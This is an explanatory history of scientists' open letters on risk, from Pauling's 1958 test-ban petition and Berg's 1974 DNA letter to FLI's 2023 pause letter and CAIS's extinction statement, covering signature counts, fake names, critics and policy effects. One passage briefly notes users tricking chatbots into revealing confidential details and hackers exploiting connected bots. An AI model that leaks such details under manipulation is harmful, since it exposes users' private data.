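# Scientists' open letters and statements on AI risk: credibility, costs and policy effects

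## Scientists' public letters before 2023

Scientists' open letters on AI risk are short public texts in which people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) warn of its dangers and usually call for action. The two best known date from 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit that does research and advocacy on AI risk, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. More letters have followed, into the autumn of 2026, and some researchers have signed statements opposing them. Scientists were writing public letters about other risks decades before modern AI. A chemist used one to oppose nuclear tests in 1958, and a group of biologists wrote one about their own experiments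 in 1974, with very different results.

### How a public letter is made

The July 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, is typical in form. The idea came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was the organiser, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). A letter's organiser is the person or group that drafts the text, recruits the first signatories and runs the launch. FLI's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) is four paragraphs long and mostly warning. Its last sentence calls for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

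Before publishing a letter, the organiser invites first signatories, whose names then go to the press. Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* reports about 1,500 of them for the weapons letter. Journalists received the press release under embargo, so they could prepare their stories but not publish them before a set hour. Robohub (2015) posted the release. Russell presented the letter on 28 July at a press conference in Buenos Aires, at the opening of a large AI conference.

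After the launch, anyone could sign the letter online. A day later, Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other signatories. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) later counted 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others. Researchers made up about one in seven signatories in both counts, so the large total that tends to reach the headlines mostly measures public support. The Future of Life Institute confirms email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the list. However, it marks a signature as "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the person or can link to a public declaration.

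The word "researcher" covers anyone who does or has done technical work on AI, whether at a university, a company or an institute. An advocate works to change policy or public opinion, usually for an organisation set up for that purpose. Some people are both, such as Max Tegmark, who is FLI's president and a physics professor at MIT.

Open letters give advocates expertise they could not claim alone. Scientific American called the 2015 weapons letter significant because so many of the people who know most about AI and robotics had signed it, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) welcomed it as "swelling the ranks" of its movement. In return, researchers get staff, a press list and a shared date for speaking out. They may also want to protect their field's reputation. The 2015 signatories wrote that most AI researchers do not want others to "tarnish their field" with weapons and so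 provoke a public backlash against AI.

### The Berg letter of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA from different organisms that has been spliced together in a laboratory. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had built a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that copies itself) with genes for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline, and had put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Several scientists who heard about this at a conference raised their concerns with the National Academy of Sciences, whose president asked the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg for help. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg had already held back part of his own work because a colleague had warned him that genes from a tumour virus might get into *E. coli* cultures, and he could not be certain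 that his staff were safe.

On 26 July 1974, *Science* published a letter from eleven scientists, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked colleagues throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. The first was building plasmids that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second was linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. For work with animal DNA, they asked only for care. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to set up an advisory committee, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

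Many biologists protested the halt, but Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, and the National Library of Medicine both write that it was "universally observed". Their wording is identical, so they probably count as one source. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. The scientists decided, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict rules, and the NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines set a grade of laboratory containment and a grade of weakened bacterium for each kind of experiment. On average, one cell in 100 million of the middle grade of bacterium should survive outside the laboratory. Legislators also proposed controls, but none became law.

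It mattered a great deal that the signatories controlled the work. Four of the eleven, Cohen, Boyer, David Hogness and Ronald Davis, are cited in the letter for the experiments it discusses. They were giving up what they asked others to give up, and the halt could begin without government action. Berg thinks the public also believed them for this reason, because the warning came from the people who "had every incentive to be left free to pursue their dream". He is judging his own initiative, but the reasoning does not depend on his being neutral. Once there were rules, the NIH could enforce them by withholding money, because it paid for the vast majority of the projects.

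The feared accidents did not happen. Berg counts hundreds of millions of experiments over thirty years with no documented harm to public health. He concludes that the halt built trust, although the safety record could also suggest that it was unnecessary. He doubted that the method would work again where economic self-interest or deep ethical conflict was involved. The biotechnology industry had barely begun in 1974, so few people stood to lose money.

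### Pauling's petition of 1958

Linus Pauling, an American chemist who had won a Nobel Prize in 1954, wanted to stop nuclear weapons tests, which only the governments that owned the weapons could end. He began in 1957 with an appeal to American scientists, which drew over two thousand positive replies within ten days. According to the National Library of Medicine, President Eisenhower complained of "scientists that seem to be out of their own field of competence". Pauling also organised a wider petition, without the help of any institution, for an international agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs "now". He took it to the United Nations on 15 January 1958 with the names of 9,235 scientists from around the world, 37 of them Nobel laureates.

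The petition eventually gathered 11,021 signatures from 49 countries, according to a critical 1960 report in *Time*. The magazine raised two objections that more signatures could not have resolved. It said that the petition had no provision for inspections to check whether countries were keeping their word, and that Pauling spoke without qualification of more "seriously defective children" when the genetic effect of fallout was still an open scientific question. Eisenhower had made a broader criticism, questioning whether the scientists were competent to speak at all.

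In June 1960 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee subpoenaed Linus Pauling. He said the subject was "Communist participation in, or support of, a propaganda campaign against nuclear testing", according to The Press' *Inquiry Subpoenas Pauling* (1960). Pauling testified but would not name the people who had helped him gather signatures for his petition, because he expected the senators to use the names for reprisals, according to Papers Past's *Anti-Test Campaign*. The subcommittee called him back that autumn, under threat of contempt proceedings for his refusal. In March 1961 it accused him of "consistent pro-Soviet bias" and claimed that communists had exploited the petition, according to The Press' *Pro-Soviet Bias* (1961).

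The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the partial test ban treaty on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them underground. Pauling received the Nobel Peace Prize that year. At the ceremony, the chairman of the Nobel committee, who was there to justify the award, asked whether anyone believed the treaty would have come about without a scientist like Pauling (quoted in Abrams 2000, *Linus Pauling*).

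Historians spread the credit more widely. In *Looking Back*, Wittner names public concern about testing as a key factor behind the moratorium that began in 1958. For the treaty itself, he gives a critical role to Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and peace campaigner who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and proposed the speech with which Kennedy reopened the talks. His essay does not mention Pauling. In a talk summarised by the Wilson Center, Wittner credited public opinion and activism with Kennedy's decision to sign. Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* also attributes the treaty to Khrushchev's readiness for an atmospheric ban once Soviet scientists had shown that they could improve their weapons by testing underground. The thesis *Containing science* argues that the US government worked throughout the Cold War to undermine the credibility of scientists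 who opposed nuclear weapons, partly by promoting scientists who favoured them, and that the result was the "consistent defeat" of the dissenters.

These accounts differ less than they seem to. The treaty addressed the fallout that frightened the public but did not stop the arms race, which the scientists most wanted to end. Pauling's petition was very likely one of many things that added to the public pressure, but it is much harder to show that a petition changed any particular decision.

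### AI researchers' texts of 2015 and 2017

Five people founded FLI in 2014: Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. In January 2015 it held a private conference in Puerto Rico with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Tallinn paid for the conference, according to CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*. The meeting produced a letter on research priorities, and CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 initial signatories on 11 January.

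In the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They mentioned "pitfalls" but not extinction, and did not call for anyone to stop their work. This modest request largely explains who signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three of the most cited researchers in the field, as well as all three founders of the AI company DeepMind and the head of the chip maker Nvidia. People who would later disagree sharply about AI risk could all support it. The letter now has 11,251 signatures.

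Participants documented one effect of the letter, which was FLI's first. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Elon Musk, who had signed it, gave US$10 million on 15 January for grants to fund the research it called for, and FLI, then run by volunteers, administered the money.

With the weapons letter that July, FLI and Russell turned to governments. The signatories argued that autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so that once any major military power built them they would become cheap and spread to terrorists and dictators. They compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported treaties against chemical and biological weapons. Like Pauling, they were asking states for a ban that they had no means of imposing. They could at most have refused to do the work, and the letter contained no pledge to refuse. (FLI collected one in 2018.)

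In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gathered researchers and executives at Asilomar, the site of the biologists' meeting, and produced 23 principles. FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the method. Staff drafted principles from existing reports and surveyed the participants, small groups rewrote the draft at the meeting, and a final survey kept only principles that at least 90% of those present supported. This measured agreement among people who came to FLI's conference, not across the field. Signatories also did not necessarily agree with every principle. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed but told FLI that the principle against assuming upper limits on AI's abilities bothered him, because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close. He was much more worried about lost jobs.

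Most of the 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are general aims such as privacy and shared prosperity. A few are closer to the later letters. Principle 21 calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks", and principle 22 for strict controls on AI systems that improve or copy themselves. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) summarises a resolution supporting all 23, introduced in California's legislature in June 2023. This is a visible effect on policy, though such a resolution does not bind developers. Principle 18 repeated the warning of an arms race in autonomous weapons, with little visible effect. In late September 2026, eleven years after the weapons letter, ministers and UN officials were still calling on states to begin negotiating a treaty, the Future of Life Institute reported from a forum it had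 co-sponsored.

### New money, new terms and the release of GPT-4

FLI was a small operation until 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens worth several hundred million dollars. It now has more than 35 full-time staff. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, and Oliver Zhang founded CAIS in San Francisco in 2022. Its main early funder was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

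The Asilomar principles use the terms "superintelligence" and "existential risks" without defining either. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Extinction risk, in this debate, is the chance that AI leads to the death of every human, whether through misuse or because people lose control of it. Existential risk also includes disasters that some people survive but from which civilisation never recovers. Someone can fear extinction without expecting superintelligence, for example because a much weaker system might help a terrorist design a virus. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and it usually loses that status within a year.

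On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use in a web browser, and millions of people were using it within weeks. GPT-4, a considerably more capable model, followed on 14 March 2023. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, training data or hardware. A university researcher worried about GPT-4 could not inspect it, let alone postpone the next experiment as Berg had done. The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter eight days after GPT-4's release, according to the date in its *FLI Open Letters*.

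## The pause letter of March 2023

The letter is dated 22 March, but FLI had placed it under a press embargo. The public first saw it on 28 March, according to DAIR (2023), a research institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru.

### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's two-page *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) argues that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society, and that nobody is preparing for them properly. It quotes an Asilomar principle that advanced AI should be planned for with "commensurate care and resources", and says that the AI labs (the companies that build frontier models) are instead in an "out-of-control race". The letter does not use the word "extinction", but it asks whether we should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might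 replace us, and risk losing control of civilisation.

The signatories also supported their case by quoting OpenAI, which had recently written that "at some point" it might be important for labs to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for training. The signatories agreed and wrote, "That point is now."

The signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules, with independent auditors, that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked policymakers for new regulators,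 tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks for AI-generated content, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Most of the argument that followed was about the pause, though none of these policies depended on it.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023) explained that the institute did not want a ban on all AI research and that companies could go on selling their existing systems. Very few developers could train anything larger than GPT-4, so very few would have to stop. Stuart Russell made the same correction in the World Economic Forum's *What the letter demanding to pause giant AI experiments is really about*. He said that governments move slowly and that he wanted a pause so regulation could catch up.

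Kahn (2023) pointed out on 29 March, in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, that the signatories had not explained how to measure a model's power or how anyone would verify that the labs had stopped. FLI replied in its FAQ that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It did not propose a threshold, and outsiders could only have estimated one because OpenAI was secretive about GPT-4.

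The Future of Life Institute (FLI) cited the biologists' halt of the 1970s to show that a pause was possible. But Berg and his colleagues were halting their own experiments, while most of the letter's signatories were asking other people to stop. FLI's PDF of the letter, made on 5 May 2023, lists over a hundred prominent signatories. Three were research scientists at Google-owned DeepMind, and two ran smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Nobody on the list gives OpenAI, Microsoft or Anthropic as an employer.

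### Recruitment, false names and the count

FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. FLI says everyone else learned of it only when asked to sign. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that FLI personally contacted hundreds of leading researchers and people in industry weeks before publication. FLI led with the names of Bengio, who had won the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The list of prominent names also includes a retired professor of chemical engineering, several physicists and a children's author, so not everyone on it was an expert in AI.

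Someone shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, when FLI was unprepared, and people began signing other people's names. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates appeared near the top. Anthony Aguirre of FLI told Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting. After the launch, Altman's name appeared again, along with the rapper Ja Rule's. The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, relaying a report in the *Guardian*, also lists among the false signatories China's president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who said on Twitter that he did not support the letter.

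FLI responded by hiding new signatures while it caught up on checking them, and said it had independently verified the names near the top. It also began to verify each new signatory, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The damage was probably short-lived, since the best-known names were real. Reuters confirmed Musk's signature, and FLI's Max Tegmark vouched for Bengio's and Harari's. But several people working in AI told Gorrell privately that they were shocked by some of the names and did not trust any of the list. The names were FLI's main evidence that experts were worried, and in the first days readers could not tell which were real.

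The false names also help explain why the published totals differ so much. Kahn reported more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March, but FLI had frozen the displayed count. Two days later, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gave more than 1,800, and DAIR's statement gave more than 2,000. The PDF of 5 May gives 27,565, while Struckman and Kupiec, writing that month, put the total at over 50,000. FLI's page has since reached 31,810.

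The figure of 50,000 does not fit the others. The total would have had to almost double within weeks of 5 May and then fall by about 20,000. Struckman and Kupiec give no source for it. They may have counted sign-ups that FLI had not yet checked, but this is a guess, and 27,565 is the safer figure for May 2023. By that count, about 87% of the signatures now on the page arrived in the first six weeks.

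### Why early signatories signed

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec wrote their study for a course at MIT in the spring of 2023. They emailed the first hundred signatories who had public addresses, and nearly every early signatory with a connection to MIT, because they expected those people to answer a message from an MIT account. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions. They spoke with 21 of the participants, and the others filled in one of two online forms. The participants came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. All of them read and approved the study's description of them.

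Almost none of these signatories had signed with much hope that the labs would pause for six months. Some thought a pause was the wrong step. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Most did not share the fears of catastrophe expressed in the letter. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said that you never agree with everything in such a document and that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

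So why did they sign? All of them thought that AI development was moving too fast, and they wanted someone in particular to hear it. Some had the developers in mind. Peter Reiner, a professor of neuroethics, thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a firm that slows down alone risks falling behind. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone with a chance of building artificial general intelligence would let researchers get in the way. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task.)

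Others were writing to regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but that regulators would. Nearly everyone also hoped to reach the public. Baeza-Yates thought the request was mistaken but signed it because he expected the famous names to give it impact. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was "too important to leave it to the free market".

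The interviewees' worries varied a great deal. Most mentioned lost jobs, and many talked about misinformation, power concentrating in a few companies, or engineers releasing systems they did not understand. Winfield was angry about how badly companies treat content moderators in poor countries. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few who worried most about human survival. He thought even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build anything more powerful than GPT-4. The interviewees did agree that AI needed substantial regulation, and three suggested controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons.

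Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge their study's limits. It has not been peer-reviewed, its sample is very small, and it leaves out researchers who refused to sign, though one former Microsoft executive who had not signed did give an interview. People at MIT are probably over-represented. Most of the dated conversations took place between 20 April and 8 May, when the criticism was well known and no lab had paused, so some participants may have remembered their expectations as lower than they had been. We therefore cannot tell from the study what share of all the early signatories disagreed with the text. It does show that serious researchers signed the letter even though they thought its main request, a six-month pause, was unrealistic or wrong, and that they said so to interviewers within weeks.

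### Objections about present harms and hype

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people whose work FLI had cited. In 2021 Gebru, the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, and the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the harms of large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT. The letter cites it first, in support of the opening claim that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks. Bender replied on Twitter that the risks "have never been about 'too powerful A.I.'". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whom FLI had also cited, told Reuters that AI did not need to reach human-level intelligence to worsen threats such as nuclear war and climate change.

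Tegmark answered that when FLI cited someone, it claimed only that the person endorsed that one sentence. This does not help him much, because the sentence is about human-competitive systems, the idea Bender was objecting to. But Dan Hendrycks of CAIS, whose work is also cited in the footnotes, defended the letter and told Reuters that it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

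Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", made a broader case in DAIR's statement of 31 March. They accused FLI of longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology that focuses on a distant future and ignores the harm AI does today. They said that companies were exploiting workers and taking data to train their models, that synthetic media were spreading, and that a few people were gaining too much power. They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" misleads people about who is responsible, because it makes the machine seem to act when companies make the decisions. They wanted laws that would force companies to document their training data and models and answer for what their products produce. They also wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers and immigrants, to have a say.

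FLI replied in its FAQ that it was also concerned about discrimination, misinformation and lost work, that it had supported laws against them, and that the two kinds of concern were "not mutually exclusive". This is partly fair. The letter did discuss propaganda, liability and "unelected tech leaders", and the four critics said they agreed with several of its recommendations, including watermarks. But the letter does not mention underpaid workers or artists whose work companies had taken, and a halt to new training would not have helped them. The disagreement is mainly about where the danger lies. A pause would target the wrong problem if the danger lies in how companies use the models they already have, but if it lies in what the next models will be able to do, documentation rules would help people foresee it without preventing it.

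Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, went through the letter's questions one at a time in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They thought that FLI had named real problems and chosen the wrong version of each:

- On propaganda, they argued that writing disinformation was never the hard part, because someone still has to spread it. They were more worried about people trusting AI systems that make mistakes. The news site CNET had published 77 articles drafted with an automated tool and later found errors in 41 of them.
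- On jobs, they thought that a high score in a bar exam showed little about whether GPT-4 could do a lawyer's work. They expected AI to move power from workers to companies.
- On loss of control, they preferred to talk about security. Users had already tricked chatbots into revealing confidential details, and hackers could do worse once the bots were connected to people's email and other applications.

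They called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates how powerful a technology is and so flatters the companies selling it. They also feared it would give those companies an excuse to keep their models secret. FLI answered that current systems were already competitive with people at many tasks and that no law of nature ruled out AGI. It said it might be wrong, but the stakes were too high to ignore.

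Kapoor and Narayanan also thought a pause reflected a "containment mindset" suited to nuclear weapons. Language models were cheap by comparison, knowledge of how to build them was widespread, and a model roughly in GPT-3's class could already run on a 2020 laptop. They wanted governments to regulate applications through product safety and consumer protection. Their objection to containment seems weaker against FLI's actual proposal. Training a successor to GPT-4 is far harder than running an older model on a laptop, and FLI was asking only the few companies capable of such training to stop. The objection would count for more against a long pause, because techniques spread and costs fall over time.

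### Whether a pause could work, and whether it was enough

LeCun and Andrew Ng, another well-known AI researcher, discussed the letter online in April. In the transcript, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, LeCun called the idea of delaying research a new "obscurantism" and compared it to the Ottoman Empire's ban on the printing press. He accepted that governments should regulate products, as they do with drugs and aircraft, but not research, which produces the knowledge that makes products safer. He also thought it was too early to make human-level AI safe, because nobody yet knew what it would look like, and compared the task to designing seatbelts for a car that did not exist.

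Russell's correction that the letter did not call for a ban on research partly answers this. LeCun also weakened his own objection later in the conversation, when he said that OpenAI's work on its GPT models was product development, not research. This was the kind of work the signatories wanted to halt. The remaining disagreement was over when regulators should step in. LeCun wanted them to act when a product reaches the public or a small trial shows real harm, while FLI wanted them involved before training. LeCun had an interest in the outcome, since Meta was building its own language models.

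Ng's objections were more practical. He argued that a pause would delay better models that would help people in education and healthcare. He thought labs in fierce competition would not stop voluntarily, and he called a government order to stop "really terrible innovation policy". He added that six months would hardly matter if AGI was 30 or 50 years away. He also rejected the comparison with recombinant DNA, because a virus could plausibly escape from a laboratory, but he saw no realistic way for an AI system to escape and outwit billions of people.

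FLI agreed with Ng that the labs might refuse, which is why the signatories had called for governments to step in, but it disagreed with him about how close AGI was. Tegmark also thought the comparison with biology supported his case. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that governments tightly regulate even research on dangerous viruses. He wanted AI companies to have to show that a system was safe before selling it, as drug companies do. Both men relied on forecasts that nobody could check in 2023. Ng's point about competition was easier to test, and events over the following months confirmed it.

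Others thought six months was far too short. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, refused to sign for this reason. In *Time* magazine that week he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, signed anyway. The letter called for a pause of "at least" six months, and FLI admitted in its FAQ that new regulation would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". But when people asked whether other countries would use the pause to catch up, FLI reassured them that six months was too short for that. This answer was hard to reconcile with a pause that could be extended. By September Tegmark was telling The Guardian (2023), without setting a time limit, that developers should not build more powerful models until they could meet agreed safety standards.

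Musk's signature caused a different problem, because some people suspected him of trying to slow down a competitor. He had co-founded OpenAI and left it in 2018, and his foundation gave FLI about $4.2 million in 2021. Tegmark called the suspicion "quite hilarious" and said that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter, which nobody seems to have disputed. But Nevada business records show that Musk had incorporated X.AI on 9 March, almost three weeks before the letter's launch, and by July he had launched his AI firm xAI, as Fortune (2023) reported. He may have sincerely wanted everyone to stop, but he was preparing to enter the race that he and the other signatories condemned.

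### The letter from AAAI's leaders

In April 2023 nineteen current, incoming and former presidents of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, published a much milder letter offering "a balanced perspective". They praised AI for predicting the structures of hundreds of thousands of proteins and for helping to screen patients for cancer. The risks they named were errors, bias, loss of privacy, misuse and effects on jobs. They did not mention loss of control or ask anyone to pause.

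Their requests were mostly about research. They asked governments to give scientists the resources to study large models and to "insightfully regulate applications". They asked companies to let university researchers use their models and to share information about their safety work. The signatories stood to gain, because university researchers were losing access to the most advanced systems, but outside access would also have made the labs' claims easier to check. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open training data, had meanwhile started a petition for a public supercomputer for AI research.

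The AAAI text does not mention the pause letter, and researchers could support both. Bart Selman of Cornell, AAAI's president from 2020 to 2022, signed both. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, appears to have signed only the AAAI text, judging by FLI's list of prominent signatories. Most AAAI signatories are also absent from that list. The society's leaders were evidently willing to speak publicly about the risks of AI, but many may not have wanted to endorse FLI's letter.

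### What the companies did

On the first morning, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not comment. An Anthropic spokesperson told Kahn it was helpful for people to start debating different approaches to AI safety, then referred him to an old blog post. Altman later complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023).

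None of the companies announced a pause. "If anything they have sped up," Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* a year after the letter, pointing to their huge investments in hardware for training larger models. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* later concluded that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. Reiner, the neuroethicist, thought in April 2023 that the companies had probably slowed down a little, but he admitted that nobody could know how fast they would have gone otherwise.

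Tegmark gave two interviews in September 2023, after the six months had passed. He told *The Guardian* that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but were caught in a "race to the bottom", in which no company could stop alone. He also said he had never expected an immediate pause. He told Albergotti that his main goal was to make people feel safe discussing a slowdown, because many were anxious about AI but afraid of looking like "Luddite scaremongers". He considered the letter a success by that standard, and pointed to hearings in the US Senate and the summit Britain was planning for November.

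A goal announced after the original request has failed is easy to doubt, and FLI had written in its FAQ, three days after the launch, that its "central hope" was for the competing companies to pause and coordinate. But people can hope for something they do not expect, and Struckman and Kupiec's interviews from that spring suggest that many early signatories saw the letter much as Tegmark later did. The public could not have known this from the text, where the pause is the first and most prominent request. By March 2024 FLI had stopped relying on the companies to act voluntarily. Aguirre wrote that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside" and addressed his appeal to lawmakers.

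## The one-sentence Statement on AI Risk of May 2023

CAIS published the Statement on AI Risk on 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter. Its signatories declared in 22 words that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by then.

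### Where the sentence came from and what it was for

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, proposed a single sentence because he thought it would win wider agreement than a longer letter. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it". People outside the field could find the idea funny. *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, April 2023) describes the White House press secretary laughing at the question of whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth.

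The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) first showed the statement to a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton. The statement then reached several major labs, where some employees signed. CAIS confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The Future of Life Institute had no such check ready when its letter leaked.

According to the preamble on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page, it "can be difficult" to voice concern about AI's most severe risks. The statement was meant to make this easier and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously.

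A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose Ana and Ben work in the same laboratory and both worry about extinction from AI. Each would raise it at a staff meeting only if they expected the other's support. If a friend privately tells each of them about the other's worry, both know that they agree. But Ana still thinks Ben believes he is alone, so she expects him to keep quiet and keeps quiet herself. Ben reasons the same way. If both names appear on a public list that the whole field reads, each knows that the other has seen it, so each can expect the other's support.

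Dan Hendrycks of CAIS thought that many researchers were in Ana's position. He told Roose it was a "very common misconception, even in the A.I. community" that only a handful of people were worried, when many would privately say they were. He called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. The famous signatories got it into the newspapers, but a colleague's name probably matters more than Hinton's to someone like Ana, so it helped that over a hundred AI professors had signed.

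### What a signatory had to accept

Hendrycks said CAIS had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because a long list dilutes the message. The table shows what a person would have accepted by agreeing with every word of each text.

| Claim | Pause letter | Statement on AI Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced AI could do grave harm to society | Yes | Yes |
| The possible harm includes human extinction | Not stated | Yes |
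| Reducing that risk belongs among the world's priorities, with pandemics and nuclear war | Not stated | Yes |
| The labs are in an out-of-control race and nobody is preparing properly | Yes | Not stated |
| Labs should immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months | Yes | Not stated |
| Governments should impose a moratorium if the labs do not act quickly | Yes | Not stated |
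| Labs and outside experts should write shared safety rules, with independent auditors | Yes | Not stated |
| Governments should set up regulators, track large computing facilities and make developers liable for harm | Yes | Not stated |

Signers of the May statement had to agree on much less about what to do, but they had to accept a more extreme danger as real. A researcher who feared only propaganda and lost jobs could sign FLI's letter in good conscience, and several did, but would have had to think harder before signing the May statement.

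The May statement dropped the call for a pause, which brought in people whom that call had kept from signing in March. Hinton was still at Google in March and had not signed FLI's letter. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic ran companies that train frontier models, so signing in March would have meant endorsing a halt to their own companies' main project. They could sign the May statement and continue that work. Twenty of the first fifty names now on the Center for AI Safety page belong to people at companies that develop AI. These companies include OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, which were missing from FLI's list of prominent names.

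Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had refused to sign the pause letter because it asked for too little, signed the statement. He told Fast Company that it was broad enough to include him because it sounded true whether you thought the problem was roughly under control or expected AGI to kill everyone by default.

Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and neither did Meta's other leaders, as CAIS noted in its press release. Judging by his objections in April, LeCun rejected the premise, so CAIS could not have persuaded him to sign by asking for less.

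### What the wording left open

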